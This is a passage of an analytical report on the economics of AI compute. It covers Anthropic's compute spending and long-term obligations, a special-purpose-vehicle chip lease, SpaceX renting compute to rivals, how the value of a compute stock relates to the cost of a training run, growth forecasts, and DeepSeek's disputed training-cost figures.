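| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 58% |

The expense for 2025 combines the revenue reported in the press with the 160% figure that Global Data Center Hub takes from the prospectus. The result is slightly higher than the leaked bill of $6.8 billion.

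The jump in the third quarter partly reflects higher prices. According to the amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. About half of the quarter's expense was therefore at unusually high prices, so converting the whole bill into chips at long-term rates would overestimate the number of chips.

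The assets are tiny by comparison. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Even if all of that had gone into AI data centres, it would have bought only about 13 megawatts at Epoch AI's price, less than 1% of what Anthropic was probably using six months earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, which also suggests that it had not bought much hardware.

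A balance sheet at that date would include the equipment Anthropic had bought and any leases that had begun, but not leases yet to begin or commitments to buy cloud computing. Anthropic would hardly count as a frontier developer if measured by the stock it owned, but the infrastructure it could use at the end of 2025 would have cost about $37 billion to replace.

### The $900.9 billion of obligations

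Anthropic's largest figure is for the future. The amendment of 10 November gives $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). They fall due over almost two decades:

| Period | Obligations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
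| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

The amount for the next twelve months is 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized compute expense. If payments are spread evenly within each period and the discount rate is 8% a year, the whole schedule is worth about $570 billion today, over a third less than the headline figure.

Press reports in October and November gave very different totals. Parekh described a draft of the prospectus with a bill of up to $750 billion, of which as much as $150 billion was still under negotiation. Once the filing was public, reporters added up different parts of it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives two totals.

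| Date | Reported by | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October | Parekh | up to $750 billion | Draft filing, including deals under negotiation |
| 26 October | Kahn | at least $475 billion | Future cloud purchases only |
| 26 October | Kahn | up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| 26 October | Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of contracts plus $125–150 billion of later computing |
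| 28 October | Mowshowitz | roughly $800 billion | Commitments in the first public filing |
| 2 November | Rijo | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases in the first amendment |
| 10 November | EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | Purchases and leases, updated |

The October filing left the total blank, so reporters calculated their own. According to Global Data Center Hub, the filing listed $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases not yet started at the end of June, plus about $245 billion of obligations from later agreements. These add up to about $832 billion, but some of the measures overlap. The filing also estimated that Anthropic would use $125–150 billion of TPU computing from 2028 to 2031. It left this estimate out of its table of commitments, but Forlini included it.

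Forlini also dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which can't be right. At that point Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases not yet started, or about $105 billion in total. Nearly all of the obligations date from 2026, and they were still changing that autumn. The commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later.

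Anthropic may never owe some of the money. AdValorem reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the first amendment came from agreements that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier securing finance for its buildings. Without these agreements, the total would have been $682 billion. Anthropic could also pay more than its minimum, because some contracts for dedicated power pass on fuel costs without a cap.

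Like the invented developer's $10 billion contract, these obligations are neither a stock nor an expense until the computing arrives, at which point a lease also goes on the balance sheet. For example, a developer might sign a five-year lease in 2026, at $2 billion a year, for machines that start running in 2028. In 2026 the lease is a $10 billion commitment. When the machines start, the commitment becomes an asset and a matching debt, each worth about $8 billion at an interest rate of 8% a year. Over the next five years the developer pays the $10 billion in rent. Adding the commitment, the asset and the five years of rent would count one $10 billion contract as $28 billion.

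Dividing $900.9 billion by $38 billion to get 24 gigawatts would be a similar mistake, because the obligations include many years of rent, electricity and suppliers' profits. Comparing yearly payments with the yearly cost of a gigawatt makes more sense. Epoch AI puts that cost at $8.5 billion, so the $117 billion a year due between late 2027 and 2030 would cover about 14 gigawatts, or fewer after suppliers' profits.

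Anthropic commits to computing capacity so far ahead because new capacity takes a long time to build. Its chief executive, Amodei, said in December 2025, according to EconoTimes, that the company had to arrange computing years before it knew how much revenue it would bring. Some of Anthropic's contracts require payment even for unused capacity.

### How one lease works

Under a 2026 financing deal, Anthropic can use $35 billion of chips without owning them. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, explains why Anthropic, Google and Broadcom did not want to own the hardware. Anthropic had no credit rating, so banks would not lend it that much. Google was already spending record sums, and Broadcom, which resells Google's TPUs, did not want to tie up its money in the chips.

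The solution was a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for a single transaction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the arrangement, which runs as follows:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
2. The vehicle, AI XPV Platform, borrows $34.5 billion against that promise. The lenders are investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo, with Blackstone and several global banks.
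3. The vehicle buys the racks. The lenders release the money in about sixteen stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
4. Anthropic pays rent to the vehicle, which uses it to pay interest and repay the loans.
5. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers what the vehicle still owes on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

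Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* found that limit, $29 billion, in Broadcom's quarterly report for June.

The debt has three layers: $6 billion of A1, $24 billion of A2 and $4.5 billion of B. The vehicle repays A1 and A2 before B, and Broadcom backs only A1 and A2. A1 pays 1 percentage point more than American government bonds, A2 pays 5.75% and B pays 8.5%. The 2.75-point gap between A2 and B would come to $660 million a year on A2's $24 billion. Part of that gap compensates the B lenders for being repaid last, so Broadcom's backing is worth less than $660 million a year.

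Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for half their price, $17.25 billion. The A lenders would get all of that and the remaining $12.75 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders would lose their $4.5 billion.

The rent has to be large enough to pay off the machines quickly. At an average interest rate of about 6%, repaying $34.5 billion in five equal yearly instalments would take $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in all. If the loans run on that schedule, the lenders don't need the chips to be worth anything after the fifth year, so they aren't relying on a six-year life.

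The Decoder puts the purchase at roughly a million TPUs. If they are TPUv7s, they are equivalent to 2.3 million H100s, almost twice Anthropic's compute stock at the end of 2025. The price would then be about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $20,000 for the GB200s in the one-gigawatt data centre. The $15,000 includes Google's and Broadcom's profits, so Google would record a lower cost for the same racks in its own buildings.

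Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres for the chips, with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. They will rent the data centres to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which will rent them to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt averages $10.6 million per megawatt and ranges from $7.7 million to $13.3 million. The average is about three quarters of the $14 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's one-gigawatt model implies for a building and its equipment. At the Lake Mariner site, Fluidstack's first lease lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the chips.

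The vehicle owns the $34.5 billion of chips and owes the debt. Anthropic's balance sheet should still show the lease of each batch of racks, as an asset and a debt, once that batch is running. Broadcom's $29 billion is a promise about the same racks, so adding it to their price would count part of their value twice. For Anthropic, the racks are a compute commitment until they start running and part of its compute stock afterwards, but they are not owned stock at any point in the lease.

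### SpaceX as owner and landlord

SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, has done the opposite. Its AI business spent $16.4 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That is 34 times what Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first two quarters combined. If all of it went into data centres at $38 billion per gigawatt, it paid for about 430 megawatts. Yet at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had only about half as much computing power as Anthropic.

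SpaceX now leases some of its computers to rivals. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists computing leases among the reasons AI brought in more revenue than Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. According to capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus records an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. At that rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to half of the AI business's third-quarter revenue. Forlini reports that later deals have raised the computing Anthropic can take from SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029.

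The rent is very high compared with the cost of the machines. Anthropic was renting about 300,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX in mid-2026 for $15 billion a year. Replacing them with GB200s would cost around $9 billion, including the building. Google's rent is also high, at $11 billion a year for roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents. The number of machines covered by Anthropic's rent is uncertain, but even 400,000 H100-equivalents would cost less to replace than a year's rent. Anthropic and Google are paying for machines that already exist and have power, while new chips might not have power for a year or more.

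Three years of Anthropic's rent would be worth about $39 billion if money costs 8% a year, so valuing these machines by rent gives roughly four times their replacement cost. That would be a bold valuation, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. The accounts of the two companies divide the same machines like this:

| Measure | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Owned stock | All of the machines | None |
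| Compute stock available to its models | None during the rental | All of the machines |
| Capital expenditure | Full price when bought | None |
| Book value | Price less depreciation | Probably none |
| Yearly spending | Depreciation, power and upkeep | $15 billion of rent |
| Compute commitment | None | $3.75 billion to $45 billion |

The entry for Anthropic's book value is uncertain because it depends on how the company classifies the contract, but an agreement that either side can end with three months' notice would not normally count as a long lease. The same clause explains why the commitment ranges from $3.75 billion, for the next 90 days to which Anthropic is bound, to $45 billion, for three years of payments. SpaceX is also assured of only three months of rent, although it has already paid for machines that it must write off over several years.

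## How the stock and the cost of one run are linked

SpaceX and Anthropic account for the same machines in very different ways, but a training run takes up the same part of a machine's working life whoever owns it. That part links the value of a compute stock to the cost of a run:

hardware cost of the run = stock value × share of the stock the run uses × length of the run ÷ service life

Suppose a developer has $10 billion of servers and network equipment with a service life of four years. It trains one model on half of the equipment for three months, or a quarter of a year. The hardware cost of the run is

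$10 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 ÷ 4 = $312.5 million.

The price of the machines drops out when we divide the stock value by this cost:

stock value ÷ hardware cost = service life ÷ (share × length of the run)

Here that is 4 ÷ (0.5 × 0.25) = 32, so the stock is worth 32 times as much as the run costs.

Electricity adds to the cost of the run. At Epoch AI's price of $24 billion per gigawatt for servers and networks, $10 billion of equipment has about 420 megawatts of IT power. Running half of it for three months uses about $31 million of electricity, which raises the cost of the run to $343 million and lowers the ratio of the stock to that cost to 29. Electricity is 9% of the total, the same as the average Cottier and colleagues found for real models.

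### What changes the ratio

The table changes one input at a time and leaves out electricity.

| Change to the example | Hardware cost of the run | Ratio of stock to run |
|---|---|---|
| None | $312.5 million | 32 |
| Run uses the whole stock | $625 million | 16 |
| Run uses a tenth of the stock | $62.5 million | 160 |
| Run lasts one month | $104 million | 96 |
| Run lasts six months | $625 million | 16 |
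| Service life of three years | $417 million | 24 |
| Service life of six years | $208 million | 48 |
| Stock worth $20 billion | $625 million | 32 |

A larger stock makes the run more expensive but doesn't change the ratio of the stock's value to the run's cost. Changing several inputs together affects the ratio much more than changing one. A six-month run on the whole stock, with a three-year life, costs $1.67 billion and gives a ratio of 6. A one-month run on a tenth of the stock, with a six-year life, costs $14 million and gives a ratio of 720. No standard factor can therefore convert the cost of a run into the size of a developer.

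The share of the stock used for one run is usually the hardest input to estimate. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* puts research at about 60% of Anthropic's computing bill for 2025, so using half of its machines for one run would have left only about a tenth of them for experiments during that run.

Service life has little effect on the size of the stock. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the world's AI computing power even if chips lasted forever. In a fleet that triples every year, chips more than three years old provide less than 4% of the computing power, so scrapping them would hardly change the total.

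Fast growth also makes the ratio depend on when the stock is counted. If the stock triples during the year, a run that took half of it in January would take a sixth in December, and the ratio would rise from 32 to 96. The fairest choice is the average stock during the run.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cluster used to train a model cost 10 to 100 times as much as the training run. They counted only that cluster, so the share of the stock used for the run is always 100%. If the hardware lasts four years, a ratio of 10 corresponds to a run of about five months, and a ratio of 100 to about two weeks. The ratio for a developer's whole stock is higher because most of the machines are used for other work.

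Their method also fits the formula if service life varies with the chips' age. Its charge for a new chip implies a life of 3.1 years, and its charge for GPT-4's older chips implies 5.4 years. Dividing 5.4 years by the run's length of 0.26 years gives 21, close to the twentyfold gap in the published figures.

### A million chips and GPT-4

The link can also be worked out in FLOP, which avoids prices altogether. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 35% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents perform

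1,000,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 3.46 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

GPT-4's training took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so they would need

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (3.46 × 10²⁰) ≈ 61,000 seconds, or 17 hours.

OpenAI's actual run took about 95 days. The calculated time stays under a day if utilisation is above 25%. At 15%, the lowest utilisation Denain and Wu assumed for pretraining, it would be 39 hours.

The same million H100-equivalents would take 31 days, or about 755 million H100-hours, to perform the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Our World in Data reports for training GPT-6 Astra. In a full year, they could do as much computation as training 520 GPT-4s or nearly 12 Astras.

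In practice, though, no developer could train GPT-4 in 17 hours. Training is a long series of steps, and in each one the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model and combine their results before the next step can start. If the run has 200,000 steps, a 95-day run allows 41 seconds for each. A 17-hour run allows 0.3 seconds, in which a million chips would have to pass the batch through every layer of the model and back, then exchange their adjustments. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic but not the exchange, so at some point the extra chips mostly sit idle.

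Larger batches allow fewer steps, but only up to a limit. As with the sample in an opinion poll, doubling a batch that is already large barely improves the result. The model then needs almost as many steps as before, so the developer pays for nearly twice the computation.

Larger clusters also break down more often. If each chip stops the job once in 50,000 hours, or about six years, a job on 25,000 chips stops every two hours and a job on a million chips stops every three minutes. Engineers would need a way to replace failed chips without stopping the others.

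A single site can now hold this much computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents as of November 2026, which makes it the largest known AI data centre. But SpaceX has rented part of it to other developers. Most large fleets, including OpenAI's, are spread over many sites, and connections between cities are slower than those inside a building.

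Even with a perfect network, the developer would have to stop all other work to put every machine on one run. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve customers, so doing this would have shut down ChatGPT. The 17-hour figure illustrates how much arithmetic a modern stock can do, but it is a poor estimate of how quickly its owner could produce a model.

### Depreciation or the price of the system

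People disagree about whether the real cost of a frontier model is the depreciation of the training system during the run or the system's full price. The two figures can be far apart, as with Astra, which OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. If these were exactly 100,000 GB200s running at 35% utilisation, the run took about 124 days.

At Epoch AI's prices, a system of that size costs about $7.9 billion, including $5.0 billion for servers and networks. If the servers and networks last four years, the run used up about $430 million of their value, plus $40 million of electricity. Astra therefore cost $470 million counting only what the run used up, or $7.9 billion counting the whole system. The $470 million is lower than the estimates based on Grok 4, partly because straight-line depreciation charges less for new chips.

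The argument for counting only depreciation is that OpenAI still had the machines when the run ended and could use them to train the next model, use them to serve customers, or sell them. Charging the full $7.9 billion to Astra would make the machines look free for later models, and charging it to every model would count the same system several times when the models' costs are added up.

This argument assumes that the machines have other work waiting or that somebody will buy them at the expected price. But a developer may have to repeat part of the run after finding a fault, so it can't promise the machines to a buyer on a fixed date. It may also want them for another large run a few months later. Customers' demand varies by the hour and doesn't rise enough to occupy 100,000 chips on the day training ends. Each idle month costs about $100 million in depreciation.

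The argument for counting the whole system is that nobody could have trained Astra with only $470 million, because the system had to exist before training began. This argument assumes that resale value is too uncertain to subtract in advance and that developers can't rent such a system for only as long as they need it.

Resale is risky because the price of used chips depends on how profitable AI is. If models earn less than investors hoped, many owners will want to sell at once. If the $5.0 billion of equipment lost value at the rate used by Cottier and colleagues, it would be worth about $4.5 billion after the run. If resale prices then halved, OpenAI would have lost nearly $2.8 billion instead of $0.5 billion. However, Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% that year. If resale prices rose as much, the used equipment would be worth $5.8 billion,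 more than it cost.

The price of renting depends on the length of the contract. A hundred thousand GB200s are equivalent to 253,000 H100s. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, within the range SemiAnalysis found for three-year contracts, renting them for 124 days would cost $1.1 billion. But a developer gets that price by signing for three years, which commits it to $10 billion. At the $4.50 that Google agreed to pay SpaceX in a tight market, 124 days would cost $3.4 billion.

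Frontier developers mostly choose the long contracts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing this way and keeps the same chips for several years. Anthropic has similar fixed commitments, but its customers are less tied to it than it is to its suppliers. *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "much of" its revenue "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments". Anthropic is also moving towards ownership, and Forlini reports that it plans to set up its own data centres.

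A developer that rents for years at a time therefore takes on most of the financial risk of the system without needing the cash to buy it. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in infrastructure, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that others had raised for it by August 2026. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

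That conclusion applies best to companies like Anthropic, whose suppliers were willing to guarantee much of the debt. A newcomer with no revenue would struggle to get the same terms. Depreciation is a fair measure of what one more model costs an established developer with other work queued for the system, but the price of the system is a better measure for a newcomer, whether it pays in cash or signs a long lease.

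### How fast the measures grow

The stock and the cost of a run are also growing at different speeds. Over the long term, the cost of final runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year up to 2023. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster rate for training costs, a factor of 3.5 a year. On the same page, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, which is consistent with the 3.5 figure.

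Developers' total spending on computing has grown at a similar or faster rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year.

The world's computing power has grown more slowly recently. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's more recent *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the stock grew only 2.6-fold over a year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* instead measures the chips sold each quarter, and that flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

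| What is growing | Unit | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of final runs, 2016–2023 | Dollars | 2.4 |
| Training cost, *Trends in AI* | Dollars | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | Dollars | 3 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | Dollars | 4 |
| Training computation of frontier language models | FLOP | 5 |
| Chips sold worldwide each quarter | Computing power | 2.5 |
| World stock, latest year | Computing power | 2.6 |

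Anthropic's factor of 4 can't be compared directly with the world's factor of 2.5, because the first is in dollars and the second is in computing power. If computing power per dollar rises 49% a year, sales that grow 2.5-fold in computing power grow only about 1.7-fold in dollars. This matches the growth in capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies, which has been 70% a year. In dollars, then, Anthropic has been growing more than twice as fast as the market that supplies it. Some of its recent increase in spending went to higher rents rather than more machines.

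Individual systems have grown more slowly than the training runs they carry out. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the speed of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year, because they had 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Relative to that speed, the computation used in training has doubled each year. Cottier and colleagues cite a 1.2-fold annual increase in training times, which explains only a small part of the difference. The rest has to come from calculating at lower numerical precision, using more of each system, or combining several sites.

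OpenAI's figures suggest that final runs have become a much smaller part of a leading developer's computing. A run's share of the yearly computing bill is roughly the share of the stock it used multiplied by its length in years, so the run's share of the bill also gives the ratio of stock to run. Astra's cost in the table is based on 755 million H100-hours at $1.50 each.

| Model | Rent for the final run | OpenAI's computing bill | Share of the bill | Ratio with a four-year life |
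|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $63 million | over $400 million (2022) | up to 16% | at least 25 |
| GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $6.8 billion (2024) | 5.7% | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.1 billion | $50 billion (2026, planned) | 2.3% | 175 |

The inputs are rough because the 2022 bill includes data, the 2026 bill is a plan, and part of Astra's training may have taken place in 2025. But the share fell about sevenfold, more than these errors are likely to explain. Much of the fall comes from growth in serving customers.

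### Choosing a series to extrapolate

These differences compound quickly in a forecast. The table assumes that the most expensive run of September 2026 cost $800 million, near the middle of the estimates for Astra, and extends that cost to September 2029 at five growth rates. The last column uses the ratio of 32 to give the stock a developer would need if it put half of its machines on the run for three months.

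| Growth rate borrowed from | Factor per year | Run in September 2029 | Stock needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on chips | 1.7 | $3.9 billion | $130 billion |
| Final runs up to 2023 | 2.4 | $11 billion | $350 billion |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | $22 billion | $690 billion |
| Training cost, *Trends in AI* | 3.5 | $34 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | $51 billion | $1.6 trillion |

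After one year, the forecasts range only from $1.4 billion to $3.2 billion, but after three, the highest is 13 times the lowest. The last column helps check whether they are plausible. Epoch AI expected the whole world's AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and the two highest forecasts would each require one developer to control more equipment than a year of spending at that rate would buy. This is possible by 2029 if capital expenditure keeps growing by 70% a year, but anyone who forecasts that the cost of runs will keep multiplying by 3.5 or 4 each year is also predicting an investment boom on that scale.

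Using the cost of runs to predict the size of developers is just as risky. Applying the factor of 2.4 to the $433 million Anthropic spent on computing in 2023 would have predicted about $6.5 billion a year for the third quarter of 2026, but the actual rate was six times that.

### The limit of world supply

A developer can grow faster than the world's supply of computing only by taking a larger share of it, and the share cannot exceed 100%. The time this leaves is

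years to 100% = ln(1 ÷ present share) ÷ ln(developer's growth ÷ world growth),

with both growth rates in computing power. In Epoch AI's illustration, where OpenAI and Anthropic grow fourfold a year from a 20% share and the world grows threefold, they would reach 100% in 5.6 years. If the world grows only 2.6-fold, as it did in the latest year, they would reach 50% in 2.1 years and 100% in 3.7. If the two developers also slow down, to threefold growth, they would have 11 years.

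OpenAI's plans already point to slower growth. It expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. At 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch AI uses, power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold in each of the two years before.

The world's stock of AI chips also limits the size of training runs. At 35% utilisation, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have done Astra's computation in two days. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year and the world's stock 2.6-fold, the largest run five years later would need every AI chip in the world for about 52 days. Other developers and paying customers would need those chips too, so training runs would have to grow more slowly well before then.

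Faster growth in supply would postpone the limit but would be extremely expensive. If chips improve by 49% a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year for the world's stock of computing power to grow fourfold annually. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, and the 2029 figure is roughly 7% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

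Supply also responds slowly. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity for 2028 has to be under way in 2026. Until new sites open, developers that want more computing power have to outbid each other for existing capacity, which helps to explain the 30% rise in GPU prices.

Chip production can still jump from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their computing power came to 2 million H100-equivalents, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments and more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in worldwide sales is slowing further, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

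H100-equivalents may also understate the supply of computing power for some uses. Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in the year when its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A developer that mainly needs machines to run agents could grow faster than the count of chips suggests.

The stock would keep growing even if spending levelled off. Suppose the world's stock is 100 units after growing 2.5-fold in a year, so 60 of the units are new. If spending then stays flat and chips improve by 49% a year, the next three years add 89, 133 and 198 units. Ignoring the retirement of old chips, the stock grows 1.9-fold, then 1.7-fold, then 1.6-fold. The stock of a developer with a constant share of the world's computing power would grow at the same rates, far below the fourfold growth of recent years.

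## DeepSeek: one developer, two figures

DeepSeek gave a figure of $5.6 million for training V3. Patel and colleagues estimated the servers available to it at $1.6 billion, which is 287 times as much. In the worked example above, the stock was worth only 32 times as much as the run. Both dollar figures were in the news in January 2025, and some people concluded that DeepSeek had understated its costs.

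### How DeepSeek reached $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek multiplies the chip-hours of the final run by an assumed rent. Training on a trillion tokens took 180,000 hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048. V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first stage took

14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 chip-hours.

DeepSeek then trained the model to handle longer texts and finally tuned its answers:

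| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The cluster needed about 57 days for all three stages. The $2 hourly rate is an assumption, and DeepSeek runs most of its own data centres, so it probably never received a bill for $5.6 million. Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the same chip, which would make the total $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

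DeepSeek states next to the total that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its effect. The excluded work includes developing methods that V3 reuses from its predecessor, V2. According to Patel and colleagues, one of these methods, which reduces the memory a model needs to answer each request, took several months to develop.

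The table also omits the cost of training the model from DeepSeek's R1 series that helped teach V3 to reason, and the cost of staff. Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150, which would cost $15 million a year even at an average of $100,000.

### Do the chip-hours fit the model?

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of it consists of separate parts called experts, and only a few of them work on each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Epoch AI used the standard formula to check whether 2.66 million chip-hours were enough to pretrain such a model:

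6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI assumed a version of the H800 with a peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, which V3's training used for much of its arithmetic. The utilisation was then

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600 × 1.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 23%.

If the chips were the version that calculates as fast as an H100, utilisation was 17%. Either figure is low for a large run, so DeepSeek could have finished in the time it reported without implausible efficiency. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and thought the harder question was why the run had cost so much.

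Training the model creates heavy traffic between chips, because its experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to reach eight of them in almost every layer. Epoch AI calculated that sending the data to the experts just once per layer would take 11 days over the cluster's slower network, and training needs several such exchanges. DeepSeek kept the chips calculating during the exchanges and moved much of the traffic onto faster connections inside the servers.

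*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses its own formulas and gets a similar result, about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is much lower than DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumes a lower price per hour. Neither check can prove that DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, but that figure is close to the 13.4 trillion that a common rule of thumb gives for a model with 671 billion parameters.

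When V3 came out, Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had taken 11 times as many chip-hours to train as V3, on a similar amount of text. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3 uses. This difference in design is enough to explain the difference in chip-hours.

### What the $1.6 billion covers

Patel and colleagues estimated the cost of DeepSeek's whole fleet of chips. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The other 30,000 were presumably H20s, a later version for the Chinese market. DeepSeek had many H20s on order, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived yet.

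Those chips add little computing power for their number, because an H20 has only about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed. With 30,000 H20s, the fleet would come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, or 6% of what OpenAI probably had at the end of 2024.

DeepSeek also shared the fleet with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer and became a separate company in May 2023. The chips were in several places and were used for High-Flyer's trading as well. The $1.6 billion is therefore an upper limit on DeepSeek's own part of the fleet.

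Only a small part of the count comes from disclosures. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the United States restricted exports of such chips, and DeepSeek disclosed the 2,048 H800s it used for V3. At the prices used in this section and for GPT-4, those machines cost about $370 million. Patel and colleagues were "confident" that the companies had spent well over $500 million on hardware, but they introduced the figure of 50,000 chips with "we believe". The count is plausible, since Nvidia had made over a million chips for the Chinese market in nine months and DeepSeek had advertised jobs with access to tens of thousands of GPUs.

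V3's small share of the fleet's computing time is a reason for some doubt about the estimate of 50,000 chips. That many chips provide 438 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 0.6% of those hours. By comparison, GPT-4.5's run took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing bill for 2024. DeepSeek may have run unusually many experiments, or High-Flyer may have used much of the fleet. Many of the chips may also have arrived after the run, or the estimate may be too high.

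Patel and colleagues also put the cost of operating the clusters at $944 million, which probably covers four or five years of housing and running the machines. The fleet would need about 73 megawatts, and at Epoch AI's American prices, electricity, maintenance and staff would cost about $66 million a year. Adding the yearly charge for the buildings brings this to about $200 million.

Reports of the estimate vary because the article contains several totals: over $500 million for GPUs, $1.6 billion for servers, and about $2.5 billion with operating costs included. The chips are also easy to confuse, and Patel and colleagues corrected claims that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. TechSpot presented the $1.6 billion as the "true costs" behind R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. It also attributed V3's chip count and $5.576 million figure to R1.

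### A third figure between the two

Dividing $1.6 billion by 50,000 chips gives $32,000 per chip with its share of the server. At that price, the machines that trained V3 would have cost

2,048 × $32,000 ≈ $66 million.

This figure is also uncertain. If the $1.6 billion includes High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, the average falls to about $27,000 per GPU and the cluster's cost to $55 million. A building for the cluster would add about $42 million at Epoch AI's prices.

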